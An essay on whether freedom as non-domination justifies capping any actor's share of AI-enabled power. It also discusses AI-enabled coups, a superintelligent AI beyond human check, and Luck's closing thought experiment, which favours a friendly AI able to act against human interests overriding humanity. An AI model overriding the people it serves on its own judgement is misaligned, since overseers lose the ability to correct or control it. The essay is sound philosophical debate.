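# Republican non-domination as the moral basis for capping AI-enabled power

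## What a power cap limits and what its justification must show

A power cap is a permanent ceiling on the share of AI-enabled power that any one actor, such as a state, alliance, company or person, may hold. The idea is part of a wider debate about AI and the concentration of power, where the main worry is that a small group controlling very capable AI systems could come to rule everyone else and make that rule last. That debate is mostly about how to prevent this outcome, but a cap also raises a moral question. Its defenders must explain why it is right to restrict actors in advance and permanently, even if they have done nothing wrong.

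### What counts as AI-enabled power

The German sociologist Max Weber understood power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Drawing on Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including against the resistance of others. Two features of this definition matter for a cap. Power is a capacity, so an actor has it even when it isn't using it. Power is also relative, since what an actor can do against resistance depends on how much others can resist.

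AI-enabled power is the part of this ability that comes from controlling AI models, chips, and whatever AI systems operate, such as drones, factories or tax offices. A general whose conscripts obey him out of habit has power, but it is not AI-enabled. It becomes AI-enabled once software he controls flies his aircraft.

A cap applies to shares of power rather than amounts because power over others is relative. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong that maps the subject, distinguishes the power to bring something about from power over somebody, which means getting a person to do what he does not want to do. Everyone can gain the first kind at once, but the second is closer to a fixed sum, especially in military and political matters. If every actor's AI systems became ten times as capable overnight, every actor could produce more, and none would necessarily gain power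 over the others. A cap on shares permits that kind of growth, but it stops an actor at the cap from outgrowing the others, which is a real drawback if that actor has the best ideas.

A share of power is harder to measure than to define. The LessWrong post follows the sociologist Michael Mann, who divided power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. Actors can convert one kind into another only to a limited extent. A powerful official at the FBI, for example, may struggle to become rich. The available figures for AI describe inputs. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Each of these percentages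 is a share of something different, and TSMC does not control the systems that run on its chips. Outside AI, *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which focuses on pressing global problems, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1 percent, though the LessWrong post puts the United States at 26 percent. Anyone enforcing a cap would have to use an approximate stand-in for power, most likely compute, meaning the chips and processing time that AI needs.

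A power cap would also have to specify who counts as one actor. *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) argues that a government can monitor a company on its territory and take control of it by force once the company looks too powerful. If a cap counted the two separately, the government could add the company's share to its own with a single decree.

### How AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation

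Even without a constitution to limit them, brutal rulers could do little without other people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and according to 80,000 Hours, running Amazon takes 1.5 million. A ruler who wants to crush a province needs soldiers and clerks, and each of them can refuse. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher 2025) calls such checks "implicit guardrails". Employees turn down unethical tasks, whistleblowers alert the public, most soldiers would not fire on civilians even if ordered to, and officials who dare not refuse can still work slowly.

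Seizing power runs into the same obstacle. Political scientists model a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best move depends on what the others do. An officer who joins a failed coup may be shot, so he joins only if he expects enough colleagues to join too. The plotter therefore has to change all their expectations at once. A ruler in office similarly depends on a small circle of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on him.

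Ordinary people also have leverage because their work is valuable, and they can withhold it by striking. They pay taxes, and they work more productively when they are healthy and happy, so a government has a selfish reason as well as a moral one to look after them.

AI could weaken these dependencies one at a time. An army of autonomous weapons can follow orders with no possibility of mutiny, which 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* lists among the routes to a military coup. AI systems that draft, decide and monitor can replace officials who might otherwise delay orders. Stead and Hobbs add that a head of state or of a company could use loyal systems to carry out decisions directly, without relying on an inner circle. If AI also does most of the economy's work, strikes lose their force, and a government that draws its revenue from a few AI companies no longer needs its citizens to be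 productive. 80,000 Hours concludes that neither strikes nor uprisings would be effective if the economy and army were fully automated.

AI can also concentrate power by widening the gap between states or companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which access to compute leads to better models, better models attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. If AI systems take over AI research, the leader's advantage could grow much faster. A state or company could then face no refusal from within and be too far ahead for outsiders to resist.

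Nobody has yet seen this happen, and it depends on AI systems that do what their operators want. The LessWrong post assumes that researchers have more or less solved that problem. According to 80,000 Hours, power might also stay spread out because competition may put strong models in many hands, AI-driven research may speed up less than expected, and would-be dictators may hesitate to rely on machines that could turn on them. The older checks could fail too, and a few battalions have sometimes taken a country. But they did so by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene, so the rest of the army still had a choice.

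The important question for a cap is who could still resist once the old frictions are gone. The LessWrong post says that "we inherited them" and that nobody designed them. If refusal by soldiers and workers no longer has any effect, only actors with AI-enabled power of their own can still resist, and how much they hold relative to the strongest actor affects everyone's security.

### Proposals and laws by late 2026

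No known law caps one actor's share of AI-enabled power, though an obscure one may exist. 80,000 Hours lists remedies such as training AI systems to follow the law, auditing them for hidden loyalties, sharing access widely and building data centres in democracies outside the United States, but none of these is a numerical cap.

The closest proposal to a power cap in the research literature is the set of "balance of power guarantees" in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which rely on AI chips with built-in mechanisms that enforce agreed rules. In the simplest version, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' compute by withholding an operating licence. According to the paper, blocs would probably not use this veto regularly, but it would give lagging states something to bargain with when they ask a leader to slow down or share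 its technology. The aim of keeping any one state from getting too far ahead is close to that of a cap, but the scheme sets no permitted share and covers only states. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* similarly proposes an international body that controls compute. States could halt this body through collective off-switches or, in extreme cases, by acting alone, to prevent it from becoming a tyrant.

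Forethought reaches something close to a fixed share by a different argument. If the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) could become a de facto world government, Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes becomes more attractive, because under one person, one vote the country that multiplied its population fastest could seize control. But these shares only divide votes within the project, which might itself hold nearly all power.

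Other plans limit everybody equally. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines an agreement under which states prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres. The agreement would still permit people to run existing systems, and one actor could own most of those. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says one purpose of the delay is to avoid putting unprecedented power in a few hands, though the method is still to slow everyone down.

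Existing law sets numerical limits on compute, but they depend on the buyer's country. *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* (Crouse, 2025) reports that under the American rule on AI diffusion of January 2025, eighteen allies could buy without limit, while many other countries could each receive the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips unless a buyer obtained special status. Trusted companies could place only a small percentage of their computing capacity around the world. In November 2026 the United States issued a new rule that rescinds the earlier one, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that the new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more compute than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.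 Its stated purpose is to keep buyers from getting round "existing restrictions on access to sensitive American technology", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The strongest actor sets these limits for others in order to stay ahead, whereas a cap on AI-enabled power would bind the strongest actor first.

Two bills in the US Congress would shift some control over AI from companies to the federal government, one through ownership and the other through oversight, reducing the companies' share of power but increasing the government's. According to a critic at the American Action Forum in *An End to AI Competition*, Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would levy a tax worth half the equity of any AI or advanced robotics company that grosses more than $200 million. The Secure AI Act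 of 2026, analysed in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, would require developers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency access to them. Private ownership schemes can also leave power concentrated. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would spread shares in an AGI company among investors around the world, but its example includes a class of shares with 1,000 votes each, so a few shareholders could keep control even if profits were widely spread.

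### Three grounds and five tests

There are three competing moral grounds for a cap. The first, non-domination, is that people are unfree when another agent has unchecked power to interfere in their basic liberties, even if the agent never uses it. This idea comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, not the American party. The second, welfare, is that people's lives can be expected to go better if nobody holds too large a share of power. The third, anti-oligarchy, is that a cap stops a few from turning wealth or other resources into control of the rules.

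Each feature of a cap calls for its own piece of justification, and together these make five tests.

A cap binds even actors that treat everyone well, so its defender must explain why good behaviour is not enough. Stead and Hobbs hold that AI-derived power causes harm only when someone exercises it in a way that disempowers others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly holds that concentration alone does not establish a prediction of catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that one must also show how influence turns harmful and why the available corrections fail. 80,000 Hours grants that rulers who felt perfectly secure would have less reason to repress anyone and might let people live in great material comfort. If the case for a cap rests on abuse alone, it supports action against abusers. Justifying a cap on a well-behaved leader requires a further claim, either that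 the risk of abuse is too great to accept or that holding such power is objectionable in itself.

A defender of a cap must also explain why power needs a ceiling and not only oversight. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends independent oversight bodies with subpoena power, and if such bodies worked, a cap would add little. One reply is that overseers need resources comparable to those of the actor they oversee. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems. Another reply is that the overseer may become the problem, an objection *The Intelligence Curse* raises to putting AGI under a single national authority. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, prefers "bright-line rules" set in advance to antitrust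 enforcement after the harm. But this supports early rules in general, including bans on owning two kinds of business together, and not caps in particular.

*Permanence* needs its own justification. Forethought favours an explicitly interim arrangement, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years. It argues that designing the ideal government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better later, with AI's help. This is a serious objection to any permanent rule written now. A case for a cap that rests on present ignorance will no longer hold once people know enough, but one that rests on irreversibility may last longer. AI systems could keep a dictator's values in force after his death, so a single lapse in the rule might be impossible to undo.

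A cap would cover people who disagree about religion, the economy and democracy itself, so people with different values must be able to accept the case for it. Dislike of strong rulers is not common ground. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project. The case does not need unanimous support, but it should not depend on one view of the good life being better than the rest.

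Lastly, the justification must give a level for the cap, or at least a method for finding one. The principle that nobody should have too much power is consistent with a cap of 30 percent or 90 percent. A defender of the cap also cannot just choose the lowest number, because wide diffusion has its own dangers. For example, capable systems are harder to monitor when many actors have them.

### Five blocs

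The tests can be applied to an invented example in which five blocs, A to E, hold all the AI-enabled power in the world. A holds 40 percent, B 20, C and D 15 each, and E 10. In one variant, nobody intervenes and A grows to 60 percent, leaving the other four to divide the rest. In another, a cap holds A to 30 percent, and B, C, D and E hold 23, 18, 18 and 11, roughly in their original proportions. The example treats each bloc as a single actor, so the percentages describe only the power relations between blocs. Even a bloc with 10 percent could tyrannize the people who live in it.

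## Making the case from freedom as non-domination

The case from non-domination relies on a theory of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit has been developing since 1990. By his own account, it began as "dominion", an idea he and John Braithwaite used in their work on criminal justice. He reworked it as "anti-power" in 1996 and as "freedom as non-domination" in the book *Republicanism* (1997). *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) restates the theory and defends it against Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who sympathises with republicans but thinks people's real complaint is about being someone else's inferior.

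The republican model of freedom is Roman. A Roman slave depended on the will of a master, the *dominus*, and was unfree however much latitude the master gave him. The law protected a free person's ability to do as he wished within a standard range of choices, whatever anyone else wanted. On the modern view that Isaiah Berlin made famous, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. That view seems to imply that a slave is free if his master never interferes with him, which republicans think is plainly wrong.

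### What counts as domination

Pettit builds the theory from single choices. Another agent interferes in a person's choice when it removes, replaces or misrepresents one of her options, or credibly threatens to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates this with a bicycle. Running over someone's bicycle removes the option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding it after a repair, and telling a gullible person that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option. A penalty also counts as a replacement, because the person can then choose the option only with the penalty attached.

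An agent dominates a person in a choice when it has the power to interfere "at will, or more or less at will". Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. Even if the employer lets her say whatever she likes at election time, she speaks with the employer's permission. Pettit denies that this latitude, which the employer could withdraw, is liberty.

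Republicans traditionally call such power arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit already explained arbitrariness as a lack of controls on power in 1997, and he now prefers to speak of control directly. Power can be arbitrary even when its holder uses it wisely, because the word describes who controls the power. Some critics suspect that it also contains a hidden value judgement.

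Pettit reserves the serious complaint about domination for the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society and that all its members can enjoy together. This leaves out trivial cases, such as a stranger taking the last seat in a café. His examples of basic liberties are managing your own affairs, associating with others, moving house, getting access to material resources and making contracts. The law has to define these liberties in detail so that one person's liberty doesn't crowd out another's. The list also changes with technology, so using AI systems might join it if people could no longer find work or deal with officials without them.

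Under Pettit's eyeball test, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The reasons have to come from the other party's power to interfere, not from anyone's feelings, since a timid person may fear a harmless neighbour and a brave one may defy a tyrant. An agent can even dominate people who never find out about it.

Pettit holds that an agent unaware of having the means to interfere doesn't, strictly speaking, have the power to interfere, and so doesn't dominate anyone. Oddly, this means that a government that hasn't discovered its AI systems could shut down a neighbour's electricity grid isn't yet dominating the neighbour's people. A cap on compute would restrict that government anyway.

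The eyeball test also allows a good deal of inequality. Trivial penalties don't matter, and Pettit thinks social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to stop the rich from using some of their powers. Because the test doesn't require equal power, anyone who uses it to argue for a ceiling on power needs a further argument.

### Power an agent has now and power it might get

Kolodny's main complaint is that republicans worry about mere possibilities. If a ruler treats people well, why should it matter that he treats them badly in some imaginary world? Pettit replies that Kolodny treats two facts as one. It may be possible *for* an agent to interfere in your life, because the agent already has the power to do so. Or it may only be possible *that* some agent will gain that power, because the agent doesn't exist yet or lacks the resources.

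Pettit sees two grounds for concern when an agent already has power over you. One is the probability that the agent will use it. The other is that you are subject to that power at all, and this ground is just as strong when its use is unlikely. When nobody has such power yet, concern should depend only on how likely a dominator is to appear.

If bloc A holds 60 percent of AI-enabled power and nobody can stop it from interfering in the lives of people in the other four blocs, it dominates them, even if its intentions are excellent. If A holds 40 percent and the others can still stop it, it dominates nobody outside its borders, though it might one day.

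This creates a problem for the defender of a cap, because a cap works in advance. It would hold A to 30 percent while the other blocs can still resist, before A's power has wronged anyone abroad. So the defender can't claim that the cap ends domination. She has to make a claim about probability, that without the cap A or some other actor is likely enough to get unchecked power. But it makes no difference to her argument what the actor would then do with that power.

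The line between the two kinds of possibility may also be blurrier than Pettit suggests. Suppose A could reach 60 percent within a year just by deciding to, and nobody could prevent it. Pettit would class an agent that might gain the means to dominate as only a possible dominator. Yet if gaining those means depends only on A's will, A can arguably already interfere at will, by a slower route. A defender of a cap could therefore argue that a runaway leader like A dominates people even before it reaches 60 percent. But many strong actors would then count as dominating, and Kolodny's charge that republicans find domination everywhere would regain some of its force.

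### Three powers of a state and their remedies

Republicans want a state because law protects people from private domination, but the state could itself become the worst dominator. Pettit divides this danger into three powers.

A state might force people to stay within its borders, which Pettit calls corralling. The remedy is a constitutional ban on the practice that the citizens as a whole uphold. Pettit doesn't count it as domination that everyone has to live in some state, since the whole world now consists of states.

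A state might single people out and treat like cases differently. The remedy is the rule of law, which requires general and fairly stable laws that people can know and that different agencies interpret in the same way. Pettit thinks this would probably work only if the constitution also divided the authorities into centres of power that check one another, with at least an independent judiciary.

Finally, a state that treats everyone uniformly might still choose the laws however it liked. Pettit relies on democracy to check this power. Citizens choose legislators and monitor other appointments, and any person or group can contest what the authorities do, in the courts, in the media or on the streets.

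Even so, some people will lose, as when a majority decides to build a prison next to someone's house. Pettit's test is whether the loser has good reason to think this was just tough luck. She is dominated if the decision depended on the authorities' hostility or indifference. The test can still be met if some officials disliked her, as long as the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision without their dislike. She can keep campaigning against the prison even if the test is met, and she may be wrong about whether it has been met.

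All three remedies assume that citizens can enforce them. When a government ignores a ruling or cancels an election, somebody has to refuse to go along, and AI could make refusal ineffective by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse. The constitution would still list limits on the government, but the government could choose whether to observe them.

The remedies also don't extend across borders. Suppose A decides to cut off the cloud services on which E's hospitals run. A resident of E has no vote in A, has little hope of suing there successfully, and shares in no system that would have reached the same result without ill will, so she can't put the decision down to tough luck. Even if A is a model democracy at home, it may dominate everyone outside it, which makes relations between blocs the most natural place for a cap.

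### Domination by banks, platforms and developers

Philosophers have already used the theory of freedom as non-domination to judge existing AI, though mostly to argue for accountability. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, looks at systems that help make decisions in healthcare, the courts and public administration. People can't avoid these systems without leaving society, whereas they can give up Facebook if they accept some disadvantages.

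Maas starts by disagreeing with Shoshana Zuboff, the theorist of "surveillance capitalism". As Maas reads her, Zuboff treats lost freedom as an effect of uncontrolled power. On this account, Google found an unregulated space and made people less free by using it to collect their data and steer them. Maas argues that people had already become less free when they came under a power they didn't control, and that the steering made things worse.

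One of Maas's examples is a bank that uses a machine-learning system to assess loans. The applicant needs an approval that only the bank can give, so she depends on the bank and on the developers who shaped the system, which gives them power over her. Maas thinks this power becomes domination because the system is opaque and its behaviour partly depends on what it has learnt, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible or contest a refusal. Publishing how the system works wouldn't be enough, because a dictator who is open about how he will rule still dominates his subjects. Consultation fails for a similar reason if the developer decides whom to consult and what to do with the answers.

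Maas's account is less convincing about who dominates whom. A bank dominates the people it assesses, but Maas also claims that "potential successful innovators" dominate everyone in a digital society, because the economy lets companies release new technology before any rules exist. By Pettit's distinction, though, a company that may one day invent something is only a possible dominator. Maas draws here on theorists who think that social structures can dominate, so a defender of a cap who accepts that view can follow her, but one who relies on Pettit cannot.

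Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's 1996 definition of domination to advertising and social media algorithms. Under this definition, an agent dominates someone if it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain of that person's choices. In one of Hamilton's cases, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because targeted advertisements on other devices might spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. The example is weak because a surprise proposal is hardly a basic liberty, and because the advertisement would spoil the surprise by accident. Hamilton himself quotes Pettit's view that unjust interference is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices.

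Hamilton's political cases are stronger. When a man used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI blocked his access to stop the bid. That may have been sensible, but a company made the decision and the voters had no say. Hamilton also points out that the executives of multinational platforms decide what people in other countries may say, and that no single country can hold them to account. He therefore recommends supranational institutions, along with more control for users.

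AI could also reduce domination. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own, so replacing an official's discretion with an algorithm removes one person's power over another. They add that this holds only if people can challenge the decisions and the algorithm does not simply pass on the will of its makers.

These applications offer little support for a cap because they barely depend on an actor's share of the world's AI-enabled power. A small bank with a tiny share can dominate a loan applicant, and a 30 percent ceiling would not give her the right of appeal she needs. The closest thing to a ceiling that Hamilton mentions is European legislation limiting how much user data technology companies can accumulate, because it restricts what the companies hold as well as what they do.

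### The argument for a cap, step by step

The case for a cap can be set out as six premises.

1. An agent with unchecked power to interfere in people's basic liberties makes them unfree, even if it never uses that power.
2. People are entitled to protection from such power, even when its holder has done nothing wrong.
3. An actor with a large enough share of AI-enabled power is able to interfere in the basic liberties of people outside it.
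4. Once an actor's share passes a certain level, no outside check on it survives.
5. Without a rule to prevent it, some actor may well pass that level, and the others could not then bring it back.
6. A permanent ceiling below that level would prevent this, and no milder measure would.

If all six are true, there should be a cap.

The usual objection to premise 1 is that it is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard examples: a gentle giant could overpower his neighbours, a born persuader could talk the gullible out of their savings, and a devoted carer could harm the person she looks after. If all of them dominate others, domination is hardly worth complaining about. A good reply is that power counts as domination only if its holder can use it without serious risk of punishment. The giant would go to prison if he attacked his neighbours, so he doesn't dominate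 them. This reply suits the case for a cap because it limits domination to power that penalties don't restrain.

Andreas Schmidt argues that equal shares of power would not rule out domination. On his view, two equally good gunslingers in a lawless town dominate each other because each has unchecked power over the other. Others reply that domination always involves unequal status. If Schmidt is right, two blocs with 30 percent each could dominate one another's people, and a cap would only partly prevent domination.

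Premise 2 explains why it is right to restrict an actor that has done nothing wrong. Pettit argues that people can have a complaint about domination even when there is no offender, as long as someone can put things right. If a new technology makes people's skills redundant, for example, they have a complaint against a state that could help and doesn't, even if nobody is to blame. Likewise, a cap on a well-behaved leader would repair the institutions without accusing the leader of wrongdoing. Within a country, people can bring the complaint to the state. No such body exists between blocs, so the defender has to show that several states together owe this protection to people who aren't their citizens. That is plausible, but Pettit's argument about the state doesn't establish it.

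Premise 3 is close to true by definition if "share" means share of AI-enabled power, since that power is the ability to get one's way despite resistance. It is much less secure if "share" means something an inspector can count, such as chips. A company that owns a third of the world's AI chips, and rents them out under contracts that courts enforce, can't do whatever it likes to its customers. The argument also needs a step from blocs to people, because Pettit assumes that dominating a collective matters only because of the effect on individuals. If A can dictate E's tariffs but can't interfere with anything that people in E need for a flourishing life, republicans have much less reason to object.

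The fourth premise is the weakest because it rests on argument alone, without empirical findings. The argument is that most checks on power depend on people who could refuse to cooperate. A court has no troops to enforce a ruling against a president. Once machines replace the officials and soldiers who would follow the ruling, it has only as much force as some other actor can put behind it. An actor strong enough to defeat all the others then has nothing to fear from courts, treaties or public opinion.

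But some checks don't depend on matching the strongest actor's power. A country with a few nuclear weapons can deter one with thousands, because it only needs to threaten more damage than an attack would be worth. Building licences into AI chips, as has been proposed, would let weaker blocs disable much of a leader's compute. This might still work if the leader held 70 percent, as long as it couldn't make or unlock chips by itself. The level at which checks fail would also depend on how easy attack is compared with defence. If defence is easy, a bloc with 10 percent may be safe from one with 60, but if attack is easy, A may dominate E at 30 percent. The cap in the example would then be too high to protect anyone in E from A acting alone.

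So premise 4 is too strong. A better version would be that above some level, which nobody can yet state, people can't rely on any outside check. This is enough for the argument, because domination comes in degrees. Someone protected by a safeguard that may or may not work isn't adequately secure, and she has good reason to be careful about what she says to the actor it is meant to restrain. But the revised premise supports a weaker conclusion. If checks get gradually less reliable as an actor's share grows, the argument shows that larger shares are worse, but not that a permanent cap has to be set at one particular share.

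The second half of premise 5 follows from premise 4. If no outside check works on an actor, no outsider can force it to give up its share. This is also the best republican reason for making a cap permanent. Whether anyone is likely to get so far ahead is an open empirical question, and reasons why power might stay spread out, such as strong competition or slower progress than expected, count against the premise.

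Non-domination doesn't quite justify a permanent cap either. It supports a ceiling only for as long as checks fail above it, though that could be forever. If somebody built a check that reliably constrained an actor with 80 percent, the republican reason for stopping that actor at 30 percent would disappear.

### Why a republican should want a ceiling

Republicans themselves resist premise 6. They usually want power to be controlled and don't much mind who has more of it. Hamilton reports that in 1996 Pettit listed three ways to reduce domination: protect the weak, regulate how the strong use their resources, and give the weak resources of their own. Pettit's latest paper similarly calls for laws that reduce asymmetries of power, welfare provision for people who need it, and public authorities that check one another. He proposes no ceiling, so a rich citizen can keep his fortune as long as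 he can't use it to push others around.

The best argument for treating AI-enabled power differently is that the usual remedies for domination assume an enforcer. The law can stop a rich employer from bullying his staff because the state that enforces it is far stronger than he is, so republicans can let him stay rich. No such enforcer exists for the strongest bloc, or for a company that has become more powerful than its government. Only the combined strength of the others can hold such an actor to the rules. Whether any check exists then depends on how power is distributed, and a cap protects the distribution that makes a check possible.

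The separation of powers gives republicans a precedent for capping AI-enabled power. A constitution that bars the government from also acting as judge limits the powers it may hold, regardless of how it would use them. The analogy is partial, because a constitution divides power by function while a cap limits its quantity. But the reason for both is that no one could hold an actor with all the powers to account.

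Someone might object that it would be better to strengthen the weak than to hold back the strong. But a cap on shares allows for this. Suppose A has 40 units of AI-enabled power and the other four blocs have 60 between them. A can get down to 30 percent without giving up anything if the others grow to about 93 units, an increase of a little over half. A could sell them chips or share its models. Protecting and resourcing the weak are then ways of complying with the cap, and A faces a hard limit on its own growth only if the others can't keep up. (The price is more actors with dangerous systems.)

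A harder objection is that the cap is either unnecessary or useless. If the other blocs are strong enough to enforce it against A, they are strong enough to stop A from abusing its power without it. If they are too weak to stop A, they are also too weak to enforce the cap.

Enforcement can come before abuse. The other blocs can enforce a limit on bloc A's growth now, while they hold 60 percent. If they wait for A to misbehave, they may hold 40 percent by then and be unable to stop it. A check on conduct has to keep working for as long as A exists, whatever A becomes, whereas a ceiling only has to work when A tries to cross it, and at that point the others should still be able to act. A breach of the ceiling is also easier to detect, since a huge data centre is easier to notice than a bad intention.

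This answers the dilemma only if the others can tell when A is nearing the line and agree to act when A reaches it, and a coalition that can do this has power that may also need to be checked. The argument also gives republicans a reason to stop an actor before checks fail, but no reason to push shares towards equality below that point. If good oversight works on an actor with 35 percent, a republican should be content with oversight.

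### Arguing from domination without arguing from abuse

People who set out to argue from domination, even careful writers, often end up arguing from the risk of abuse. In her introduction, Maas insists that uncontrolled power is itself the loss of freedom, but in her chapter on machine learning she says domination is wrong because of the psychological damage caused by a "constant threat of abuse". This argument from harm would fail if the people under the power felt fine, and it would weaken as the threat became less likely. Hamilton supports his political argument partly with the Myanmar military's use of Facebook to incite genocide against the Rohingya, a horrifying exercise of power that we can condemn without a theory of unexercised power.

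The eyeball test makes the slide easy, because it mentions good reason for fear, and what people fear is abuse. The words "or deference" matter here. Someone in E may be quite sure that A won't attack her country and may still have reason to keep on A's good side, to avoid criticising it and to ask before she does anything it might dislike. Her access to medicine or money depends on its goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes this as a position in which "you will sink or swim, depending on their say-so". (A ruler whose kindness was certain and unconditional would put even this reason under strain.)

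An argument from non-domination should still hold if the probability of abuse is zero. "A bloc with 60 percent of AI-enabled power might one day attack the rest" fails this test. "People in the other blocs keep their liberties only as long as that bloc allows it" passes, because it describes their position today. A case for a cap that rests mostly on claims like the first is a welfare case. It may be a good one, but the writer has to defend the probabilities, and an actor with a long record of decent behaviour can reasonably dispute them.

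The republican argument has one legitimate use for probabilities. The defender of a cap has to estimate how likely some actor is to escape every outside check, since the cap is meant to prevent that. She can do this without forecasting what the actor would do afterwards.

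## Testing the case on a ruler who is kind and bound by rules

A ruler whom nobody expects to abuse power tests the republican argument. Suppose bloc A has grown to 60 percent and treats the people of the other four blocs well, though they couldn't stop A even by acting together. This is benevolent dominance, unchecked power held by an agent that means well and acts that way. A republican has to say that people in B, C, D and E already have a complaint.

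Whether they do may depend on who runs A. It might be a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, that takes orders from nobody. It might be a person, the Director, whose loyal AI carries out whatever she decides. Or it might be an AI that obeys a written constitution. All three could be equally kind, but the free AI's kindness would depend on motives that its designers gave it or it developed by itself, the Director's on her character and health, and the constitutional AI's on a text that someone wrote and someone may be able to amend.

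A cap that listed only states, alliances, companies and people as actors would not cover an AI that answers to nobody, so its drafters would have to list such an AI as an actor in its own right.

### Why a friendly AI might still be a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined computers taking control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligence ask how to ensure that it keeps caring about human welfare, which they call the Friendly AI problem. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that solving this problem would do nothing for human freedom, because people could still act only as the AI allowed, just as a pet with the run of the house depends on its owner's permission.

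The philosopher Sparrow starts from Pettit's 1997 account, on which power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests of the people it affects, as they themselves judge them. Even if a friendly AI tracked those interests, Sparrow argues, that would not be enough, because it must be forced to. A benevolent dictator who interferes only for people's good does so by choice, and could choose otherwise. Sparrow holds that power is compatible with liberty only if it is "hostage to reason", which requires both that the ruler give reasons people accept and that people who aren't convinced can stop the ruler. With governments, citizens can overthrow them as a last resort.

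A more modest AI might ask people what they want and then do it, like an executive serving a legislature. Sparrow grants that this idea has some merit, since people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But consulting people doesn't give them the power to stop the AI. Writers on superintelligence generally want it to be friendly because they assume it could defeat any human attempt to restrain it. If that assumption is right, the AI refrains from harming people only because it doesn't want to.

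Sparrow also expects people to pander to such a machine, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them, and to struggle to make plans while worrying how it will react. These predictions add little to the case, because they would not apply to a ruler people trusted completely.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the risk of superintelligence seriously should reconsider AI research itself. That goes well beyond a cap, which would let research continue and forbid only one actor becoming too strong for the rest. His conclusion follows only if nothing could check a superintelligent AI. Several such systems controlled by rivals might check one another, and a cap would then answer his complaint about each system, though perhaps not about all of them together.

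### God and the value of being free

Not everyone objects to being an AI's pet, and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, has said he would welcome it. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) uses the example of a flight to explain why the disagreement matters. People board planes although a few crash, because the best case is that they arrive safely. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home without asking about the odds. So if life under a friendly AI is the best that superintelligence offers, it matters whether that life is good.

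Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in three premises, which come to this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligent AI would dominate them, so they should not want one to exist.

Pettit's theory supplies the first two premises, and Sparrow adds the third. Luck tests the third by putting God in the place of the AI. He borrows a minimal conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God would interfere only for good reasons, and might well consult people first. But people couldn't remove him from power or look him in the eye as equals. Everything that makes the friendly AI a dominator makes God one too. Anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, must therefore reject one of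 the premises.

Luck finds no relevant difference between the AI and God that would justify keeping premise 3 for the AI and dropping it for God, so he gives up premise 1. Sparrow had said that human freedom would survive only if the AI could not act against human interests. To test whether anyone should want such an AI, Luck imagines two futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly AI to transform itself, grows decadent despite the AI's efforts, and decides to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the second, the AI can, and it steps in before the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates people.

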